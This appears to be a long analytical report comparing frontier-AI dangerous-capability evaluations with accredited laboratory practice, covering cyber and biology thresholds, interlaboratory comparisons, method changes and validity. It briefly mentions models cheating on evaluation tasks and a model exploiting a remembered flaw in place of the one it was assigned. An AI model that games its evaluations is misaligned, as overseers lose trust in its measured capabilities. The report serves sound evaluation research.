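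OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for the final verdict. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through another it remembered. OpenAI then built a set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In longer tests that experts supervised without giving hints, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

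A guard band would add little to these last two results, since one legitimate success proves that a model can do a task. The doubt is about the word "many" in the definition. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, reported 86 successes on 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers and mobile phones, but none on fully hardened targets. Irregular's evaluations ran without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the problem). Whether a browser and an operating system can stand for many systems is a judgement about the definition, and more attempts on the same targets would not settle it.

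For biology, OpenAI does use numbers. It compares scores with "indicative thresholds", which for the High level come mainly from how well human experts did on the same questions. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes:

| Set of questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
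| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. OpenAI does not state whether two would have been enough.

The tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how refusals are treated. With only 60 questions, a one-sided 95 per cent guard band for chance would be about 10 points wide, and adding it to the unadjusted score would give 74 per cent, still under the threshold of 80. Counting refusals as successes added 27 points, which put the score over the threshold. This is a cautious decision rule that OpenAI had already used in earlier system cards.

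OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. It compared Astra with four thresholds and found it short of all of them. On predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble, for example, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The test used 1,100 sequences, so a guard band for chance would be only about 0.04, and Astra would still fall below the threshold. But OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, and comparing a lower bound directly with a threshold ignores the elicitation gap. OpenAI reduced this gap by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, but it set no margin for better prompts or tools. It based three of the four thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

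### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It has since deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, again treating it as CB-1.

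In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the decision that the related model Mythos 5 was not CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For the later Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence and agreed that the model was probably not CB-2. It objected to how much the verdict depended on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also suspected poor elicitation in an automated test of RNA design. Human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had a million tokens and two hours of tool use, which the review estimated gave the humans 2 to 10 times more resources. It also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any assessment of these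 risks by a third party with access to unpublished information.

Anthropic has also redefined its CB-2 threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now concerns the ability to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears more demanding. A laboratory that changed the limit between two samples would have to say which limit each verdict used.

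Anthropic may also have changed how it resolves doubt. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and Anthropic deployed it under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In 2026, a less clear judgement about Mythos 5 still counted as "does not cross". The evidence in 2026 may have been stronger, or the rule may have moved closer to simple acceptance, but readers cannot tell which without a stated level of acceptable risk. Anthropic's current policy also puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card for Mythos Preview.

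### Precaution or a number?

One side of the dispute about these verdicts holds that a vague threshold is tolerable if developers err on the side of caution, because a company that applies strong safeguards whenever it is unsure doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold lies. OpenAI's response to Astra supports this view, since the company tightened its controls more than three weeks before the final verdict.

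Caution also had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders. As ILAC notes, a rule that reduces the customer's risk always increases the producer's. A cautious label also becomes less informative over time. As models outgrow the evaluations, developers will be able to rule out fewer capabilities, and a label that every new model receives no longer distinguishes between them. The developer must then rule out the next level up, where the safeguards cost more.

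The other side objects that numbers would give a false impression of precision. A threshold of 0.55 would itself be a guess. Suppose experts' estimates of the right threshold averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining their disagreement with the uncertainty in the score raises the chance that the invented model is over the threshold from 16 to 33 per cent. An evaluator that reported 16 per cent would be ignoring the disagreement about the threshold, which is the larger source of uncertainty.

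This is a good reason to publish the spread of the experts' answers, but a weaker reason to do without numbers. The limit of 10 micrograms of lead per litre was also a judgement, yet laboratories still apply it as an exact figure, and toxicologists can debate the limit separately from testing the water from any one kitchen tap. The comparison is imperfect because everyone accepts that less lead in the water means less harm, while a lower score on a set of hacking tasks may not mean a less dangerous model, and a decision rule cannot fix that.

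A rule can also be agreed in advance when the threshold is imprecise. For the Critical cyber level, OpenAI could have listed ten hardened systems before testing Astra and stated how many successful attacks would count as "many". For CB-2, Anthropic could ask each expert to estimate the probability that the model crosses the threshold, and apply the stronger safeguards if the median is above 5 per cent. The estimates would be rough, but "cannot rule out" would then have a stated meaning, and outsiders could compare the verdicts on successive models.

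## Do different evaluators get the same result?

A guard band that applies to every evaluator, like the one in anti-doping tests, would have to be based on data about how far evaluators' scores differ. Accreditation bodies also want such data because it can reveal consistent errors. A laboratory whose instrument always reads 5 per cent low can repeat a test a hundred times without noticing. The laboratory can find the error by measuring a certified reference, if one exists. None exists for capability scores, so the main way to find such errors is to compare results with other laboratories.

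Clause 7.7 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires both internal and external checks. According to EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance for European medicines laboratories, a laboratory must record its internal checks so that trends are visible. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison is available, through proficiency testing, other interlaboratory comparisons or both. ILAC (2024), in the policy now numbered TECH-1-008, tells accreditation bodies to ask each laboratory for a plan for taking part in these comparisons. The plan should reflect the laboratory's risks, which include scarce reference materials, an unstable technique and results with serious uses, all of which apply to AI evaluators.

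### How laboratories score a comparison

Repeatability conditions keep everything the same over a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the place, people and equipment differ, and sometimes the procedure does too. A claim that two evaluators reproduced a score therefore means little unless they state what differed between their runs. If two teams run identical files on the same server, for example, they come closer to testing repeatability than reproducibility.

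A common way to judge a laboratory's result against a reference value is the normalised error:

E = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty, and a value of E between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose the invented laboratory reports 9.4 ± 0.8 micrograms of lead and the reference value is 10.0 ± 0.3. Then E = −0.6 ÷ 0.85 = −0.7, which is satisfactory. If the laboratory had claimed ± 0.4, the same reading would give an E of −1.2, which is unsatisfactory. The formula therefore tests the laboratory's claimed uncertainty as well as its reading. A laboratory can still pass by claiming a very large uncertainty, so somebody has to check that the claimed uncertainty is small enough to be useful.

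Two evaluators without a reference value can still use the formula by putting the second evaluator's score in place of the reference.

### Three institutes and one model

In the clearest comparison of this kind, a pilot from late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions. The questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and reading comprehension questions from SQuAD2.0, some of which are unanswerable. The last column gives the standard deviation of the three scores, calculated from the published figures.

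| Questions | US | UK | Singapore | Spread between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.2 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 | 4.7 |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was low because of limits on the length of the model's reasoning and the way Singapore's software extracted answers. The institutes found this by sharing code and logs. Singapore could have rerun its own test many times and got about 90 per cent each time.

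The remaining gap between the American and British GSM8K scores is harder to judge, because the institutes did not define their ± figures. The figures match one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.2, and E is 1.6 ÷ 1.56, or 1.02, just over the limit of 1. If the published figures were already expanded uncertainties, E would be 2.0. Both values of E are probably too low, because the institutes used the same questions, which cancels most of the random variation from the choice of questions. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts and scored 0.2 points apart. The British team used other examples, which may explain part of its lower score.

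On SQuAD2.0 the American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, and E is about 9. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. No team made a mistake, but the stated uncertainties left out the effect of elicitation. E would have been 1 if each institute had stated an expanded uncertainty of about 6.6 points. These were old, easy question sets with few settings to choose, while evaluations of agents have many more.

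### The 2025 exercise on agents

The network ran a second exercise, on several languages, in February 2025 and published a third, on agents, that July. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part in the third exercise. The United States was the only one of the network's ten members that did not. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the third exercise.

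Singapore led the first part, which tested whether agents behave safely when a task involves fraud or sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two anonymous models, once per task. The other institutes translated the tasks and labelled the results in their own languages. Because Singapore ran the main tests, the exercise could not show whether other institutes would have got the same scores, but it did show how much graders differ. Two language models also judged the results. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human labels in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Some human annotators forced every unclear case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked such cases as impossible to judge.

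Britain led the cybersecurity part. British, Australian and European Commission teams ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 tasks from Intercode, another set of hacking challenges. All three teams started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same command-line and Python tools. Each team then changed different settings and held the rest constant.

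This design measures robustness more than reproducibility, because Seah and colleagues pooled the results to estimate the effect of each setting and did not compare the three teams' baseline scores. Most settings had little effect. Doubling the token budget made almost no difference, and neither did two alternative prompts have a significant effect, though Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5 per cent to about 62 per cent with them. A higher temperature reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. These results could reassure evaluators, but only about fairly weak models. The two models succeeded in about one in ten attempts on Cybench, and AISI has since found that newer models gain much more from larger budgets.

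### Developers and outsiders

Comparisons between companies' results and those of independent evaluators are rare. When CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests". These covered more ground but didn't produce scores that could be compared.

When a developer reruns an outsider's benchmark, the two scores can differ greatly. As described earlier, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing how the official harness handled the model's memory, a larger difference than random variation could plausibly explain.

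### Comparing verdicts

The normalised error needs a number with an uncertainty, so it doesn't work when evaluators report only whether a model has a capability. Coding yes as 1 and no as 0 makes the difference between two evaluators either nothing or the whole scale, with no sensible U to divide by. (A later section describes a security laboratory that misapplied the formula.)

One substitute is the agreement rate, the share of models on which two evaluators reach the same verdict. It can look impressive by accident. If two evaluators each called one model in ten dangerous at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of models. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the most that was left to gain:

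kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 90 per cent observed agreement, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, which is only moderate.

Food microbiologists prefer to compare laboratories by their probability of detection, the share of samples containing the target that each laboratory finds. This needs many samples per laboratory. In AOAC's example, each of the ten laboratories tested only three portions at each contamination level. At the level where 70 per cent of portions tested positive, an ordinary laboratory would miss the target in all three portions 2.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of the ten would do so in 24 per cent of such trials. With 20 portions each, a laboratory that found the target in fewer than ten would be much more suspicious, since chance alone produces that result about 2 per cent of the time. AI evaluators could run the same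 comparison with positive controls in place of contaminated food.

### What a proficiency scheme would need

A scheme needs an organiser with no stake in the results, so a developer would be a poor choice, and an institute that organises a round should not also take part in it. ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for such organisers, and UKAS accredits providers to it.

The organiser then needs a model that stays the same for every participant. A frozen open-weight model is the natural candidate, and the organiser could run it on its own servers to give all participants the same software and hardware. The organiser would have to check for drift before, during and after the round. Proficiency testing providers commonly require drift to stay below 0.3 times the standard deviation they use for scoring. If that standard deviation were 5 points, the limit would be 1.5 points. Detecting a change that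 small takes about 4,200 attempts per check, assuming the within-task variance of the earlier example.

The organiser must keep tasks secret from participants and developers until the round ends, and then retire them. The organiser must also decide what the round is testing. If everyone gets the same tasks and the same prompt, the round reveals faults in running an evaluation, such as Singapore's problem with extracting answers. If participants get the same tasks but choose their own prompts and tools, the round also tests their elicitation. If they wrote their own tasks, the round would test the whole process, but it would be hard to tell why their scores differ.

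Choosing which value counts as correct is also difficult. Many schemes use a consensus of the participants, which works when errors both raise and lower scores, but elicitation errors mostly lower them. On SQuAD2.0 the middle score of the three was Singapore's 77.5, so a consensus would have marked the American team as 5 points too high, even though it had got the most out of the model. For rounds that test elicitation, a better reference would be the highest score whose transcripts pass a check for cheating.

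Finally, the scheme needs enough evaluators. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman and Fajgelj, 2010) advises basing schemes with fewer than 30 laboratories on certified reference materials, which AI evaluators don't have. If scores varied as much as they did on SQuAD2.0, the average score would have a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points with seven evaluators and 0.9 with 30. The network has only ten members, and not all of them run models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined its three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but has no documented model run of its own. To have enough evaluators, the scheme would need private ones to join.

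Nobody appears to run such a scheme for capability evaluations. The network's exercises come closest, but they were meant to improve methods and did not score the participants. A smaller project that followed, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), combined Singaporean and South Korean scenarios and scoring criteria in one joint evaluation.

A laboratory can still be accredited if no proficiency testing scheme is available. ILAC regards a scheme as available only if a competent provider offers it without having to develop it first. Otherwise the laboratory proposes an alternative, and the accreditation body must verify that it ensures valid results. In a 2026 draft of its policy, UKAS suggests reference materials and repeated tests, but evaluators can easily do only the repeated tests. A comparison among a few evaluators would be more convincing, and ILAC accepts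 such comparisons. European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2018) applied to groups of up to seven laboratories, and the 2026 edition refers to "a few".

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Evaluators can agree on a wrong result. In the 2025 exercise, the prompt for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any team using the same task files would have had the same problem. Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in the transcripts of 40 per cent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but the true success rates were probably higher than the reported ones.

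A comparison shows only the errors that differ between evaluators. Suppose a faulty set of tasks lowers every evaluator's score by 6 points, and each evaluator's own errors have a standard deviation of 2. The scores will also have a standard deviation of about 2, and comparing them won't reveal the 6-point error. AI evaluators are especially prone to missing shared errors because they use the same public tasks, frameworks such as Inspect, and language models that grade answers. All three teams in the cyber exercise ran Cybench with software that CAISI had written.

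Even written conclusions can share an error. In the statistical analysis, a higher temperature hurt Model E's performance, but the report's list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the report, repeats the error, so comparing the two documents would not reveal it.

Some participants in a comparison should build their own harness and write their own tasks, so that a bug in one shared set of files can't explain why they reach the same verdict. Their scores will differ more, and the differences will take longer to explain. Positive controls also help, because the organiser knows which skills they contain without relying on any participant's score.

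## Can an accredited method change every few months?

A laboratory may claim accreditation only for the methods in its scope, but AI evaluators revise their methods often. METR enlarged the task set behind its time horizon in January 2026, corrected the calculation in March and published another revision in November. If an assessor had to approve each change first, an accredited evaluator would often have no accredited method for the newest models. Accreditation bodies have partly solved this problem for other laboratories with flexible scopes.

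### Who may change what

A fixed scope lists each test that the laboratory may report as accredited. To add or modify a test, the laboratory applies for an extension, and the accreditation body assesses the change before the laboratory can use it under accreditation. For a flexible scope, the body instead assesses how the laboratory develops, validates and approves its methods. The laboratory may then change them within agreed boundaries without asking first.

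The definition of a flexible scope comes from ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies themselves. It limits changes to those within the competence that the accreditation body has confirmed. European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023) adopts this definition, and ILAC's rules, which Global ACI inherited, also allow both kinds of scope. The invented lead laboratory could hold either of these entries:

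| | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Drinking water | Drinking water, river water and groundwater |
| Quantity | Lead, 0.5 to 50 micrograms per litre | Metals |
| Method | In-house method W12, by mass spectrometry | In-house methods by mass spectrometry, validated under procedure Q7 |
| Current methods | W12 only | See the laboratory's list L2 |

If a customer asks for a cadmium test, a laboratory with the fixed entry has to apply for an extension. A laboratory with the flexible entry can validate a method for cadmium, add it to list L2 and report the result as accredited. It can't switch to a different kind of instrument on its own authority, because UKAS (2019) excludes new analytical techniques from flexible scopes.

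Customers can't tell from a flexible entry which methods are currently accredited, so the laboratory has to keep an up-to-date list of them and normally show it to anyone who asks. A method goes on the list only after the laboratory has validated or verified it and an authorised person has approved it. Until then, European Accreditation requires the laboratory to tell the customer that it cannot issue an accredited report and how the extra work will affect price and delivery time.

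Each change also needs a record, which UKAS expects to show how the laboratory developed and approved the change, how it evaluated the risks, why it made any modifications and who was responsible. Before each scheduled visit, UKAS asks for a list of the activities carried out under the flexible scope and examines a sample of the records. It may also ask for the records of the first few changes soon after granting the scope, or for a single record between visits. European Accreditation wants the sample size to depend on risk, and suggests that assessors look at the validation, the quality checks and the training of the staff involved.

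A laboratory that approves changes it should not have can lose its flexible scope or its whole accreditation. UKAS also requires it to tell the affected customers in writing that their reports fell outside its scope.

### METR's new task suite

METR works outside this system, but its published changes show how the rules would apply. In Suite 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks carried over unchanged. At the same time, it moved its tests from Vivaria, its in-house software, to AISI's framework, Inspect. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320.

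METR also ran the old tasks in the new software, which roughly separates the two effects. The table gives time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For o3, the total rise of 29 per cent combines a fall of 17 per cent with the new software and a rise of 55 per cent with the new tasks. Comparing only the old method with the new one would have hidden the size of both effects. The intervals are wide, so some of each difference is chance. But when METR compared scores task by task, two of the five models it checked (o3 and GPT-4o) did significantly better in Vivaria, the old software.

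Suite 1.1 is best classed as a modified method. The core technique stayed the same, since METR still timed people, ran models on the tasks and fitted a curve. Clause 7.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to determine how a change influences a validated method, and to validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. METR acknowledged that the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly. Some models' results also changed a lot, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falling by 57 per cent and GPT-5 rising by 55 per cent. Changes this large would require a new validation, and each report would have to name the suite version.

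METR's old reports could mostly stand, because they correctly give the results of the old method. However, METR removed or revised some tasks because the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Those faults were in results it had already issued, so an accredited laboratory would have to check how much they mattered. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. For the other 19, a laboratory could recalculate the horizons from its stored results, leaving out the faulty tasks.

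METR's comparison of the two programs is close to the validation record an assessor would want. METR also ran three models on the new suite in both programs and got very similar horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. But METR did not specify in its post how large a difference would have been acceptable. The strongest of the three models was o3, so this check provides little evidence about models with horizons of five hours or more.

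### The March correction

METR's curve has two parameters for each model, the time horizon and a slope that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting software penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at too long a task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons, while it tended to reduce those of weak models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

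This was a correction of issued reports. METR calls the penalty a mistake, so the software did not follow the intended method. Clause 7.10 covers work that does not conform to the laboratory's own procedures. Under it, an accredited laboratory would have to assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work. Clause 7.8 requires the laboratory to identify what has changed in an amended report and, where appropriate, give the reason. Clause 7.11 requires it to validate software changes before using them.

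METR did much of this. It recorded the correction in its public update log and 17 days later published an explanation that compares the old and new values for every model. Anyone can quote METR's figures, so it has no fixed group of customers to notify. An evaluator in this position would have to rely on a prominent notice and on keeping the withdrawn values visible beside the new ones.

Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath were corrections, but a change that improves an analysis may only be a modification of the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and got estimates that predicted held-out results better. On that curve, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes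 to 5 hours. If METR adopted this curve, it would be modifying its method and would have to validate the new curve. It would not have to withdraw its old results, because they would still be the results the old method gives.

### Tasks that people have to judge

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs did not consider any of them useful.

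Longer tasks of the old kind would be another modification, since they extend the method's working range. Expert scoring of open-ended work is a new method, because it replaces an automatic check with human judgement, which is prone to different kinds of error. The laboratory would have to show that its experts agree with one another and can recognise a good design. Under UKAS's rule on new techniques, the laboratory would also need an assessment before it could report such scores as accredited.

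Plant-health laboratories have faced a stricter version of this limit. A 2015 presentation at EPPO, the European plant protection organisation, reported feedback from accreditation bodies that identifying an unknown pest depends on expertise and therefore falls outside both flexible scopes and ISO/IEC 17025. Open-ended exploration of what a new model might do is more like identifying an unknown pest than testing for a defined quantity.

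### A draft entry for cyber evaluations

Nothing in the rules excludes computer security from flexible scopes. Swedac (2026), the Swedish accreditation body, names cybersecurity among the areas related to its own document on them. An entry for agentic cyber evaluations might read:

| Part of the entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Item under test | Language models that work as a single agent through text and software tools, with stated settings and safeguards |
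| Quantity | Success rate on a named list of tasks |
| Field | Finding and exploiting flaws in software and networks, inside an isolated environment |
| Technique | Tasks with a goal that software can check, run in harness A or harness B |
| Flexibility | The evaluator may add, revise or remove tasks, change prompts and token budgets, and update either harness |
| References | Validation procedure V3 and the public list of current versions |

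Under this entry, the evaluator could replace 30 of its tasks with harder ones of the same kind, or raise the budget from 2 to 50 million tokens, and report accredited results once it had validated the change and updated the list. Several other changes would fall outside the entry:

- Biology tasks would be a new capability domain. The staff who can tell whether a break-in was genuine may not be able to judge a laboratory protocol, and the risk of leaked answers is different.
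- A system that directs dozens of copies of itself would be a new type of item. A harness built to record and stop one agent may fail to do either for 64.
- Tasks that people grade would be a new technique.
- A third harness would be a new key component, since nobody has yet assessed how it affects the score.

Excluding new harnesses is the most debatable choice. METR picks a harness for each model by trying several on a small set of tasks, and its options include Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products. An evaluator limited to two harnesses might underestimate a model built to work with a third. But a harness change moved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by at least 36 points, and METR's move to Inspect had a measurable effect even though METR wanted the results to stay comparable. An assessor should review changes with effects like these before the evaluator reports the results as accredited.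 A reasonable compromise would be to name more harnesses in the entry from the start and let the evaluator choose freely among them. Under the current draft, METR could have introduced its new tasks in January on its own authority, but it could not have switched to Inspect.

### Does the technique hold still long enough?

Flexible scopes suit laboratories whose core technique is stable. A mass spectrometer works the same way when the laboratory starts testing for cadmium, so most of what the assessor has checked still applies. In an AI evaluation, the tasks, the harness, the elicitation and the item under test can all change within a year. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described suite 1.1 as nearly saturated, only weeks after releasing it.

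Electromagnetic compatibility testing is a partial precedent for frequent method changes. It checks that electrical devices do not interfere with one another, and UKAS cites it as a sector that continually updates its standard methods. A laboratory with a flexible scope reviews each revised standard and adopts it if the changes stay within its competence. But committees write those standards, so the laboratory starts from a method that others have examined. An AI evaluator usually both writes the revision and judges whether it is good enough.

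European Accreditation does not require its members to offer flexible scopes, and it asks them to consider that the competence needed in a new field may not yet be fully understood. UKAS may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and review several changes before allowing any flexibility. It also asks for an application at least three months before the planned assessment, unless it agrees to another timescale. A new AI evaluator would therefore probably have the least freedom to change its methods in its first years, when it is likely to need to change them most.

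Time is also short before each model release. The runs for a METR evaluation should take about a day, but the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to repair tasks, restart runs and check for cheating. METR added results for five models between 3 and 20 February 2026, and its results page still lists recent models that it has not measured. If METR had to repeat a full validation each time, with positive controls, a study of several settings and a second elicitation team, it could miss a release.

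### Checking only what the change could affect

The best argument for allowing frequent changes is that most revisions need only partial revalidation. A chemist who changes the supplier of an acid runs a blank and some control samples and compares the results with the old ones, rather than repeating the whole study. An AI evaluator who introduces a new set of tasks has to check the answer keys and the working range and check for cheating, but the existing evidence about the harness still holds. A change in the analysis takes even less work, because the evaluator can apply it to stored results without running any model.

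How much checking a change needs also depends on which result the evaluator reports. In an independent re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An evaluator that reported only the trend could therefore adopt the change after a light check, while one that reported individual horizons would need a fuller check.

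Partial revalidation can still cost tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose the invented cyber evaluator updates its harness and runs one control model five times on each of its 50 tasks in both versions. With the within-task variance used earlier (0.1175), the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1175 ÷ 250), or about 3 points. If the two scores were equal, the evaluator could say only that the true difference was probably under 6 points. To have a 90 per cent chance of showing that a harmless update changes the score by less than 5 points, it would need about 1,000 attempts per version. Testing two control models on both versions would take 4,000 attempts, or $40,000 at the $10 per attempt that AISI paid for its largest budgets.

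The choice of control models matters more than the number of attempts. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the 50 per cent horizons of most models changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on a few public research tasks. An evaluator that tested this change only on older models would have called it minor. Partial revalidation should therefore include the strongest model available, and the evaluator should repeat the check when a stronger one appears.

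Small changes can also add up. If each of ten harness updates lowers the score by 2 points, every update stays within a 5-point limit, but together they lower it by 20 points. The evaluator can catch this by comparing each new version with a frozen original as well as with its predecessor.

An evaluator could do most of this work between releases, so that a validated version is ready when a model arrives. If the new model needs a prompt or harness that the evaluator has not had time to validate, the rules allow the evaluator to report the result without claiming accreditation. The customer would then get an accredited score from the older set-up and an unaccredited one from the better set-up. If the unaccredited score is much higher, it matters more for the release decision.

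## Does a validated method show that the test measures danger?

With an accredited score, a customer would know that the evaluator ran a validated method competently and stated the score's uncertainty. Using the score in a release decision also requires separate evidence that it tracks the danger in question. Defining the score by its procedure makes it easier to measure well, but does not show that it has construct validity, meaning that the test measures the concept it is said to measure.

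Suppose an evaluator writes 200 multiple-choice questions on growing and handling viruses. Specialists check the answer key, and the questions stay private. The test detects the knowledge in all 12 control models that the evaluator trained on virology textbooks. A new model answers 168 questions correctly, which the evaluator reports as 84 per cent, plus or minus 5 points, and a second evaluator gets 83. The developer's threshold is 70 per cent, the average score of practising virologists, so the model exceeds it even allowing for the uncertainty. The developer concludes that the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

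None of the laboratory checks support the conclusion that the test measures danger. A model may do well on exam questions, but an untrained person using it may not know what to ask, may contaminate every dish of cells, or may be unable to buy the materials. The test could also underestimate danger, because a model that does badly on exam questions might be good at working out what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph.

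The measurement theorist Michael Kane identifies four inferences that lead from a score to a decision. The guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains them, and the table applies them to the invented biology test.

| Inference | Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | Do laboratory checks supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | It answered 168 of the 200 questions correctly | A checked answer key and no leaked questions | Yes |
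| Generalisation | It would get about 84 per cent on other questions of this kind | An uncertainty that treats the questions as a sample | Yes |
| Extrapolation | It could help an untrained person with real laboratory work | Results from people who used it in a laboratory | No |
| Implications | The developer should add stronger safeguards | A judgement of the possible harm and of the cost of a wrong decision | No |

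The research report *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* also sets out this approach, in which an interpretation is an argument that leads from scores to statements or actions. Validating it means judging how plausible that argument is. More questions or a better grader would strengthen the first two rows of the table but not the other two.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, because they test for qualities such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained that construct validity becomes necessary when neither an outside measure nor an agreed set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. An employer can check an aptitude test against later performance at work, and a teacher can draw a spelling test from an agreed list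 of words. Neither method is enough for testing the danger from an AI model, because there is no agreed list of dangerous tasks and, for weapons, nobody wants to wait for real harm to check the test against.

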